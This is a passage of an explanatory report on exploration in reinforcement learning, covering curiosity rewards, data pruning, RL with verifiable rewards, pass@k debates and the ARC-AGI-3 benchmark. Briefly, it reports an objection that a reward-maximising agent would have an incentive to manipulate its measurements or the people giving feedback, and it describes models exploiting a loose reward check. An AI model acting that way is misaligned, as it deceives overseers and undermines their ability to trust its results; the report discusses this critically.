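The weight β sets how much the exploration reward counts relative to the task reward. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the exploration reward. Suppose an agent can choose to watch a familiar clock, a television showing static or an unfamiliar machine, and it predicts what it will see next.

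| | Clock | Static | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error now | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Error after one more round of training | 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Error after unlimited training | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

**Prediction error.** Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward an agent for its error, the distance between its prediction and what actually happens:

e(s, a | θ_t) = ‖θ_t(s, a) − s′‖

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ what comes next, and θ_t(s, a) the prediction of the agent's model at time t. This reward works well if everything is predictable in principle. But in the example, the agent chooses the static, which gives a reward of 1.0, and never leaves because no amount of training makes static predictable. According to *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), even with unlimited experience, the reward for watching something random falls only to the entropy (a measure of randomness)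 of what comes next, which is above zero.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The same problem can arise without real randomness if the agent sees too little of its surroundings or its model is too weak to predict them.

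One response is to predict only some features of what the agent sees. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind, which would endlessly interest an agent that tried to predict every pixel. The paper's method ignores anything that the agent can't control and that doesn't affect the agent. However, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that an agent with a remote control does affect the television, so it gets trapped again.

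**Uncertainty.** An agent can instead train several models and reward itself where they disagree:

r = Var_i[f_i(s, a)]

where f_i is the prediction of model i. If two models both give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, the variance is zero, although neither can predict the toss. If one gives an event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, the variance is 0.25, and a single observation would show which is right. With enough training, the models should all settle on the same average for static, and the reward disappears. The drawback is the cost of training and running several models.

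**Learning progress.** Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the agent for the improvement in its predictions:

r = e(s, a | θ_t) − e(s, a | θ_{t+1})

In the example, this gives 0.05 for the machine and zero for the clock and the static. But such small differences are hard to measure, and in 2017 the researchers who used the example of moving leaves wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the model would have made, then subtract the current error from it. The average matters because a single comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something. They report faster exploration of a 3D maze and higher scores on Atari games than earlier methods in noisy conditions. Their proof that the reward is zero only when the model has learned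 nothing assumes a simple form of noise. Rewarding learning progress can also fail in the opposite way to rewarding prediction error, because an agent may give up on a skill that takes a lot of practice before any improvement shows.

**Reducible loss.** Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader goal, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose the agent sees something at time t, and training continues until time T. The total improvement on it is

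[e(θ_t) − e(θ_{t+1})] + [e(θ_{t+1}) − e(θ_{t+2})] + … + [e(θ_T) − e(θ_{T+1})]

All the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves the error at the start minus the error at the end. If training goes on long enough, the final error approaches the lowest this model can reach, so the reward becomes

r = e(s, a | θ_t) − E[e(s, a | θ_∞)]

This gives 0.5 for the machine and zero for the clock and the static. It accounts for what the model can learn in practice, because a weak model has a higher final error. Setting the final error to zero gives Schmidhuber's first formula, and replacing it with the error after one more update gives his second.

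Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it while the model is still learning. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is usually easier than predicting it. But it learns from the model's current errors, so early in training it may treat what the model hasn't learned yet as noise. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, the method trained a better model than methods based on prediction error or visit counts. Bhaskara and Wang deliberately kept the test simple, so we don't know whether the critic would do as well in a realistic setting.

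The remaining signal, **regret**, helps to choose whole environments. Regret is the best achievable score in an environment minus the agent's score. If a perfect agent would score 1 and the agent scores 0.3, its regret is 0.7. Jiang and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher program generates environments for the agent, called the student, and receives the student's regret as its reward. If the teacher were instead rewarded whenever the student failed, it could build mazes with no exit. Such a maze produces no regret, because the best possible score is also zero, and neither does a maze that the student already solves. When neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the student's strategy minimizes its worst-case regret.

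Regret is hard to measure because the best achievable score in a newly generated environment is usually unknown, so the teacher has to estimate it. Regret is also high when a problem is solvable but far beyond the student. Jiang and colleagues therefore look for tasks that leave the agent room to improve, that it can learn efficiently, and whose solutions don't conflict with what works in other environments.

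### Pruning data that developers already have

Selection can also improve training on a fixed dataset. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued that loss falls slowly with more data because most new examples repeat what a model has already learned. In the alloy example, only tests near the cracking point add much, and random tests rarely land there. The researchers analysed a very simple network and found that its error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided developers could rank examples by difficulty and kept a smaller, harder share as the dataset grew. Under the scaling laws, loss falls much more slowly, as a power of the amount of data. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better.

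They also beat power-law scaling with real image classifiers, but the results depended heavily on how they ranked the images. Most existing ranking methods did poorly on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. The researchers developed one that needed little computation and no labels, and it let them remove about a fifth of the images without losing accuracy.

Choosing hard examples is riskier with web text, because much of the text that is hard for a model to predict is garbled or meaningless. In the 2023 paper *When Less Is More*, Max Marion and colleagues pruned the training text for language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They got their best results by keeping passages of medium difficulty, and some models trained on 30 percent of the original data did better than those trained on all of it.

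But this doesn't ease the shortage of text. The exponential gain is per example kept, and keeping fewer, more valuable examples requires a larger pool to select from. Sachin Goyal and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that developers should filter less as their compute grows, because strict filtering makes them repeat the remaining data more often, and each repetition helps the model less. Pruning can save a great deal of computation, but a developer that is close to using the whole stock of text can't discard much of it.

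### Choosing worlds and choosing paths

In *The Era of Exploration*, Yiding Jiang (2025) separates two choices that a learner or its developers make. World sampling is the choice of which problems to learn from, and path sampling is the choice of what to try within each one. For example, a mathematics puzzle is a world, and each attempt to solve it is a path. In pretraining, the choice is almost entirely about worlds, because the model gets access to everything in a document in one pass. In reinforcement learning, one attempt reveals only a small part of the world, so the choice of path matters too.

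Without any prior knowledge, finding good paths takes an enormous number of attempts. Jiang cites a theoretical result that, even when a table can list every situation and action, the number of episodes needed grows at least as

S × A × H² / ε²

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the allowed distance from the best possible score. With 1,000 situations, ten actions, episodes of 100 steps and an allowed distance of 1, this is about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants. For a language model, every possible passage of text is a separate situation, so starting from nothing would be hopeless. Pretraining makes the search feasible by making sensible continuations likely.

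Most of the evidence that better paths help comes from games. In Procgen, a collection of Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically, researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on levels it has never seen. Most attempts to improve performance on new levels borrowed regularisation techniques from supervised learning. Yiding Jiang and his co-authors instead combined an existing reinforcement learning algorithm with a better exploration strategy, and found that this could double performance on new levels without any such techniques. In later work, better exploration also let them benefit from more powerful networks and more compute.

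A plausible explanation is that an agent which always takes the first successful route never learns about the rest of the level. In a new level, it may soon face situations that its old route did not include. An agent that has explored more widely is better prepared for them, much as a learner driver benefits from having been near the edge of the lane.

These results may not carry over to language models. Developers mostly explore by sampling answers from the model, with small adjustments to how varied they are, and Jiang admits that cleverer methods have had few successes. He suggests that the problem may be very hard, that better exploration may take too much compute, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough.

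It is also unclear how to divide a budget between worlds and paths. A developer with a budget of a million attempts could give the model 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 puzzles, or ten at each of 100,000. The model may never solve the hard puzzles if it gets too few attempts at each, but training on too few puzzles may teach it tricks that work only on the ones it has seen. Jiang expects a law similar to the one for splitting compute between model size and data, but nobody has worked it out yet.

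### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay makes the most ambitious case for interactive data. They propose agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, instead of starting over with each conversation. These agents would act in digital and physical environments and might develop ways of reasoning that people don't use. Their rewards would come mainly from measured results rather than a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. For instance, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

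One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can add a lot when checking is quick and exact. A health assistant, by contrast, has to wait weeks to see whether its advice worked, and the result may have had other causes. Jiang and colleagues note that real-world experience is expensive and can be dangerous, so researchers usually train agents in simulators, which can produce billions of samples within hours.

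Yiding Jiang accepts most of the essay but thinks it leaves out the main difficulty, which is getting the right experience rather than just more of it. The bootstrap problem is evidence for his view, since the shopping assistant already had a steady stream of real experience and a measurable reward.

Silver and Sutton suggest that people could set broad goals and give feedback, and that a network would use both to decide which measurements to reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this leaves a basic alignment problem unsolved, because a capable agent maximising such a reward would have an incentive to manipulate the measurements or the people giving feedback. His objection is about safety, and it would matter more if the proposal worked well. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer opportunities to step in if agents acted on their own for long periods.

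### Which tasks are worth learning

Path sampling has the sensible goal of reducing the learner's uncertainty about its world, but world sampling has no comparable goal. A program could generate new mazes forever, each learnable and slightly different from the last, and an agent could keep improving at mazes without becoming useful for anything else.

Jiang and colleagues try to prevent this by scoring each possible task on more than how much the agent could learn from it. In simplified form, their score is

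learning potential + a × (distance from tasks already found) − b × (distance from chosen seed tasks)

The first distance rewards variety, and the second keeps the search close to tasks that people care about. The weights a and b set how much each matters. If b is too small, the search drifts away from those tasks and into mazes. If b is too large, the search may miss odd tasks that would have been useful stepping stones. The formula does not specify how to set the weights or how to measure the distance between, say, booking a flight and writing a proof.

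Progress is hard to measure for the same reason. Counting newly mastered tasks would give a high score to an agent that masters one maze after another. Jiang and colleagues point out that even an agent with broad abilities in Minecraft couldn't be trusted to drive a car. They suggest the internet as a better place to explore, because it is always growing and reflects what people do. An agent would still need a way to decide which of the countless tasks there to practise.

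Yiding Jiang doubts that anyone will find a neat formula for choosing environments. There are infinitely many possible environments and limited resources, so someone has to decide which ones to prioritize. He expects specialists to build environments in their own fields until there are enough examples to automate the work, much as developers learned to select pretraining data. This would be impractical if it took as many environments as pretraining took documents, but he cites early work in which a fairly small number was enough to train an agent that could explore and make decisions in very different settings.

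How serious this difficulty is depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under the occupational threshold from the first section, developers can start with the tasks people do in existing jobs. If a system has to become more general indefinitely, no list of tasks is ever complete, and something has to keep extending it. A language model could help, because it was trained on a lot of text about what people find useful or interesting. But its suggestions would be based on this passive data, so they are likely to be least reliable for tasks that nobody has written about.

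## Reinforcement learning on top of passive pretraining

In a few fields, most clearly the board game Go, developers already have plenty of useful tasks and a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded. Systems in these fields learn from data that no person wrote.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly on records of human games and partly on games against itself. AlphaGo Zero, its successor in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Before each move, it searched ahead through the continuations that its network rated highly. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improved later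 searches.

This worked because Go has exact rules and a finished game can be scored automatically and without error. Self-play also always produces a winner, even when both sides play terribly, so every game contains some information about which moves to prefer. A language model working on a hard proof has no such guarantee, because all its attempts can fail.

### One step of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the nearest equivalent for language models. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes a group of solutions, say eight. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common method, called GRPO, then compares each reward r_i with the group average r̄:

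A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A_i is about 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The parameters then move in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to solution y_i for problem x. This makes the two right solutions more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one solution had been right, its A_i would have been 2.65, so a rarer success gets a stronger push.

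Nobody has to write worked solutions, because the program checks only the final answer. But every token in a solution gets the same reward, so if a solution contains a muddled step and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the muddled step too.

When all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average, so every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often with the problems a model most needs to learn.

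If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, about one group in 125 contains a success. That may be enough for training to work, because each success makes the next one more likely. At a rate of one in a million, a single problem would take about 125,000 groups to produce a success, and no developer would keep trying for that long.

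### What the starting model has to cover

Coverage is the probability that a model assigns to good solutions. A model with good coverage of a problem will solve it sometimes, even if it usually fails, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Yiding Jiang describes pretraining as an upfront "exploration tax". In his view, this explains why small models improve so much when they train on a larger model's written reasoning, since they benefit from exploration already done for the larger model.

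Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that no clever algorithm can avoid the need for coverage. They measure it with the coefficient

C = max π*(y | x)/π_base(y | x)

where π_base is the starting model and π* is the best model that training could produce. The maximum is over all problems x and answers y. Suppose the best model would write a certain proof half the time and the starting model would write it once in 2 million attempts. C is then at least a million. The number of samples that any algorithm has to draw is at least on the order of

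min(C, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exponential term matters when the penalty is strong, because the best allowed model then stays close to the starting one.

This is a limit on computation. The number of checks can be much smaller, because a learner doesn't have to check everything it samples. Standard methods check whatever the model produces, so they also need more feedback when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues found an algorithm that uses extra sampling from the starting model to narrow the search before getting feedback. The number of checks it needs does not grow with C, and its computation grows only polynomially with C. That would be useful in a laboratory, where a computer can propose a million candidate molecules overnight but chemists can test only a few hundred.

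Exploring one step at a time can help too. If a model gets each of ten steps right one time in ten, it produces the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts. A learner that could tell after each step whether it was on track would need only about 10 tries per step, or 100 in total. Under some extra assumptions, Foster and his co-authors prove a similar result, in which the coverage of single tokens matters instead of that of whole answers. Their proofs apply to a simplified model, roughly a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

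### How next-token prediction produces coverage

Pretraining doesn't aim at coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why coverage comes with it. They define a coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π_data(y | x)/π_model(y | x) ≥ N

where y is a response drawn from the training distribution. If Cov_100 is 0.05, then for 5 percent of responses the model's probability is at least 100 times too low. Lower values are better. They prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best one. For reinforcement learning itself they make a weaker claim, that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary.

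This is because the loss is logarithmic. If a model gives a response a probability 1,000 times too low, the loss on that response is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. Severe underestimates therefore add a lot to the loss, and training strongly corrects them.

Loss is still a poor guide to coverage. The excess loss, meaning the part above the unavoidable minimum, adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so it can grow with length even if coverage stays the same. Chen and his co-authors show that

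Cov_N ≤ excess loss/log(N/e)

For a long answer with an excess loss of 10, this formula guarantees a profile below 0.1 only when N reaches about 10^44, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. In the paper's experiments with a graph-reasoning task, best-of-N sampling worked well despite large excess loss. In some runs, coverage got worse late in training while the loss was still improving.

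Expected loss and coverage can give very different results, as the rare disease from the discussion of model collapse shows. If one document in 10,000 mentions the disease and the training sample happens to contain none of them, a simple model that copies the sample's frequencies gives the disease a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage fails on only one document in 10,000. Coverage is the fairer measure for most purposes, though it understates how much the failure matters to someone who has the disease.

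Chen and colleagues also assume that the training data covers the task, because otherwise next-token prediction is unlikely to cover it. Reinforcement learning therefore still depends on passive data, which largely determines what the model can find by chance.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of passive data matters. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at different stages. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2 to about 18 percent. Some early runs did not improve at all, and these figures exclude them.

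Direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition problems. The researchers then tried a model with 4 billion parameters, and separately added 10 billion mathematics-heavy tokens to the small model's pretraining. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small one had. The extra mathematics text made the small model's gain much larger.

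### Changing coverage on purpose

Models with better coverage usually differ in other ways too, so comparisons between models can mislead. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed coverage directly. They chose a line from a film and fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce it more often and others to avoid it. Then they ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact line.

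| Model | Probability of the line before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four models, suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The formula for p and k predicts this. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps before it improved rapidly, and the models that never produced the line did not learn it.

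The researchers then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that increased as the model's output needed fewer edits to match the line. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce the exact line nearly half the time.

They did something similar with one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, with only (0, 0) in common, so the answer is 117. An unmodified model solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised this to 10.2 percent. When another language model gave partial credit for any of five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2 percent.

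Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. That seems right for the cases they tested, but they overstate it when they write that a model can learn behaviour that starts with vanishing probability. In the successful cases, the behaviour started with probabilities of 0.5 and 3.9 percent. On the mathematics problem, the suppressed model, which the researchers had trained to avoid the answer, learned several of the intermediate steps when given partial credit but still got no right answers. Such suppression may be harder to overcome than ordinary ignorance.

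Partial credit also has to come from somebody who knows the solution. The researchers could write an accurate list of intermediate results because people had already solved their single problem, but nobody has such a list for an open problem.

The starting probability doesn't fully determine how well training works. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5 to 99.9 percent on the film line, while the other model started at 3.9 percent on the mathematics problem and stalled at about 10 percent. The models and tasks differed, so the experiments don't give a general threshold above which training succeeds.

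### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

AlphaGo Zero found strategies that no person had taught it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning leads language models to do the same, and concludes that it mostly doesn't. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at the NeurIPS conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

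The researchers compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. With one attempt, the models did better after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

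An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 problems, and the starting model solves each 5 percent of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90 percent on 70 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 30.

| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 63% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues call this a narrowing of the model's reasoning boundary. They also found that the starting model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model could widen the boundary.

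Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results in these tests. With all of them, the trained model scored far lower on one attempt than the starting model did when allowed 256. So even if this training only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, it still has a lot of room to improve.

### Composing skills

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that sharpening small skills can create a large one. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

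0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently. If training raises each step to 70 percent, the probability becomes

0.7^5 ≈ 0.168

A little more than a doubling at each step makes the whole solution about 70 times more likely.

They tested this with four invented algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. In one of them, each item is three letters, and combining two items adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained the models on 12,800 problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

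Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became solvable, meaning that the trained model succeeded in at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60 percent. Training never included a problem with more than one operation, so the models had not simply memorised longer solutions.

Despite these gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an objective that rewards the average score, so training can improve many skills while weakening a few. The same process could explain why Yue and his co-authors saw fewer solvable problems at high k.

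### Bringing hard problems within reach

Cai and his co-authors tried to get a learning signal from problems that a model always fails. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by when the model first succeeded. For each model, they then picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and briefly trained it on solutions from a stronger model. Next, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle three times with each of five models.

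Reinforcement learning with the curriculum raised the average pass@256 on three sets of competition mathematics by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Reinforcement learning without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve a problem in about 38 other cases.

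Some individual results differ from the averages. For Qwen3-8B, plain reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on one 30-problem test from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly more than the curriculum did. Each problem on that test is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but this gain is too large to come from one lucky answer.

The gains also don't come from reinforcement learning alone. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning afterward, so it doesn't show how much each step contributed. Yue and his co-authors had already found that a stronger model's solutions can add abilities, so some of the improvement probably came from the teacher. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it would have to pay experts to write the solutions or find another way to get the first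 success.

Bansal and his co-authors offer another explanation for the disagreement. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning, limits exploration.

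That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and his co-authors also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments, and the starting models still overtook the trained ones. The two results may be compatible if 32 attempts is too few to reach the crossing point. The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included many worked solutions. Neither experiment shows whether either explanation is correct.

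### What pass@k can and cannot show

A score of zero at pass@128 doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. If all 128 attempts fail, we can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3 percent. A model with a true success rate of 0.0024, as in the five-step example, would fail all 128 attempts about 73 percent of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

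So Wang et al. and Yue et al. could be describing the same process. The starting model may already have been able to produce the longer solutions, but with probabilities too small to notice. Whether raising such a probability from 0.0024 to 0.168 counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, since a mathematician's proof can be called new even though it consists largely of steps that other people already knew.

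High values of k have the opposite problem, because a model can get the right answer by luck. The answers to AIME problems, which several of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess would be right one time in 1,000, so by the formula above, 256 guesses would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time and 1,000 guesses about 63 percent. Real models don't guess every number equally often, so their guesses may be better or worse than this.

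Yue and his co-authors knew about the problem, so they read the solutions to the hardest questions by hand. On grade-school problems that the models rarely solved, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME, the starting model had one for 5 out of 6, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Most of the successes were real, but the AIME sample is tiny. Their programming results are less open to this objection, because it's very hard to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

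A high pass@k is also useful only when there is a way to identify the right answer. With a proof checker, a starting model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is slow but usable. But someone asking for legal advice would have to read 1,000 contradictory answers without knowing which one was right. For tasks like that, improving the first answer matters most, even if the starting model could already produce the right answer in some of its attempts.

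All of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. OpenAI reports that one of its models produced new results on open mathematical problems, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could already do in a few hundred attempts. But outsiders can't sample the version of that model from before reinforcement learning to see what it could already do.

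### The supply of tasks and checks

Reinforcement learning needs environments, each with a task, somewhere to attempt it and a check on the result, and these can run short just as text can. The public sets in these studies are small. One of the programming models that Yue and his co-authors tested had trained on about 12,000 problems, and Cai and his co-authors drew on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. These numbers aren't comparable with the trillions of tokens of pretraining text, because a model can attempt each problem many times, but they suggest that only a small part of human work can be checked automatically so far.

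Tasks also wear out as a model improves. A group of eight correct solutions teaches as little as a group of eight failures, because every reward again equals the average. The chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

Reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same problem, scored only as right or wrong, learns from the problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight independent attempts, the chance of this is 99 percent when the model solves the problem half the time, 57 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and 8 percent at 99 percent. A developer therefore constantly needs new, harder problems, just as the owner of a fixed text collection needs new text.

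Each attempt also gives very little information, since a solution can run to 16,000 tokens and get a single verdict of right or wrong. Developers could instead use some of their computation to check answers more carefully, for instance by having another model reason through an answer before grading it.

In some fields, programs can generate unlimited tasks, such as algebra problems with exact answers like those Wang and his co-authors used. But practice on generated algebra problems, like practice on endless mazes, is useful only if it improves other skills.

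A check also has to be hard to exploit. Clay and his co-authors rewarded any output that contained the film line, so they had to penalize length to keep a model from rambling until the line appeared. The reward for near misses caused a milder problem. Models that had already learned the line did worse with this reward than with the exact check, probably because a close approximation earned almost as much as the exact line.

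Completely unreliable checks can seriously damage a model. When the same researchers trained the model OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 percent. When they used random rewards on a broad mixture of questions, its scores collapsed on all three benchmarks they tested.

Even random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics questions improved a Qwen model. Clay and his co-authors think the model already tended to give the right answers, so those answers received more of the random rewards. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the check used to assign rewards works.

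### Tasks without an automatic check

The shortage of checkable problems would hardly matter if practice on them improved everything else. A model could learn to reason from mathematics and programming, then apply that skill to teaching or management. Jiang says the tougher question is whether the skill transfers to tasks with sparse or ambiguous feedback, such as writing research reports and novels. He doesn't offer evidence that it does.

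Bansal and his co-authors provide one of the few direct measurements. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their 1-billion-parameter model's scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics were essentially unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered those scores by 4 to 8 points on average. Reinforcement learning did no harm, but there was no sign that practice in mathematics made the model better at anything else. The model may be too small to show such a benefit.

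The experiment with random rewards also suggests that the effects of reinforcement learning stay mostly within the subject of the training questions. OLMo 3 lost most of its ability at grade-school mathematics, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from about 65 to 62 percent, and its score for following instructions from about 79 to 77 percent. Improvements may be limited in the same way as this damage, which would fit Adam Hunt's tentative impression that recent models have improved unevenly.

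Every one of these benchmarks has an answer key or a fixed scoring rule, so none of them tests a model on tasks that lack one. To find out whether a model has become a better teacher, for example, researchers would have to let it teach and see how the students do. If the benefits of reinforcement learning stay within each subject, a developer aiming at the occupational threshold would need a separate source of feedback for every kind of desk work. In many of those jobs, the feedback would have to come from people, who are slower and more expensive than unit tests.

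## Tests of exploration and discovery in current systems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that tests whether AI systems can do what people first have to do in unfamiliar surroundings, which is to work out what they can do and what is worth aiming for. When a model trains on mathematics problems, by contrast, each problem specifies what counts as success. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

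### Games without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. The AI's instructions say only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. For example, the game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a new player has to discover by trying things.

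The designers wanted memorised knowledge to be useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Except in the easy opening levels, they aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

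Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public set shouldn't help much.

The winning entry in ARC Prize's summer 2025 preview contest scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the image, a simple method related to the exploration rewards that researchers give agents in mazes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the top two entries both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

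### How ARC Prize scores a game

A player that tries everything will eventually get through some levels, so ARC Prize scores how few actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level score is

(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115 percent. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent. ARC Prize stops the AI at about that point to save money. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes before each one.

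Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An AI that matched the human baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40 percent. An AI that finished all five levels with 58 percent more actions than the baseline would get the same score. The final score is the average over all games, so 40 percent doesn't mean that the AI solved 40 percent of them.

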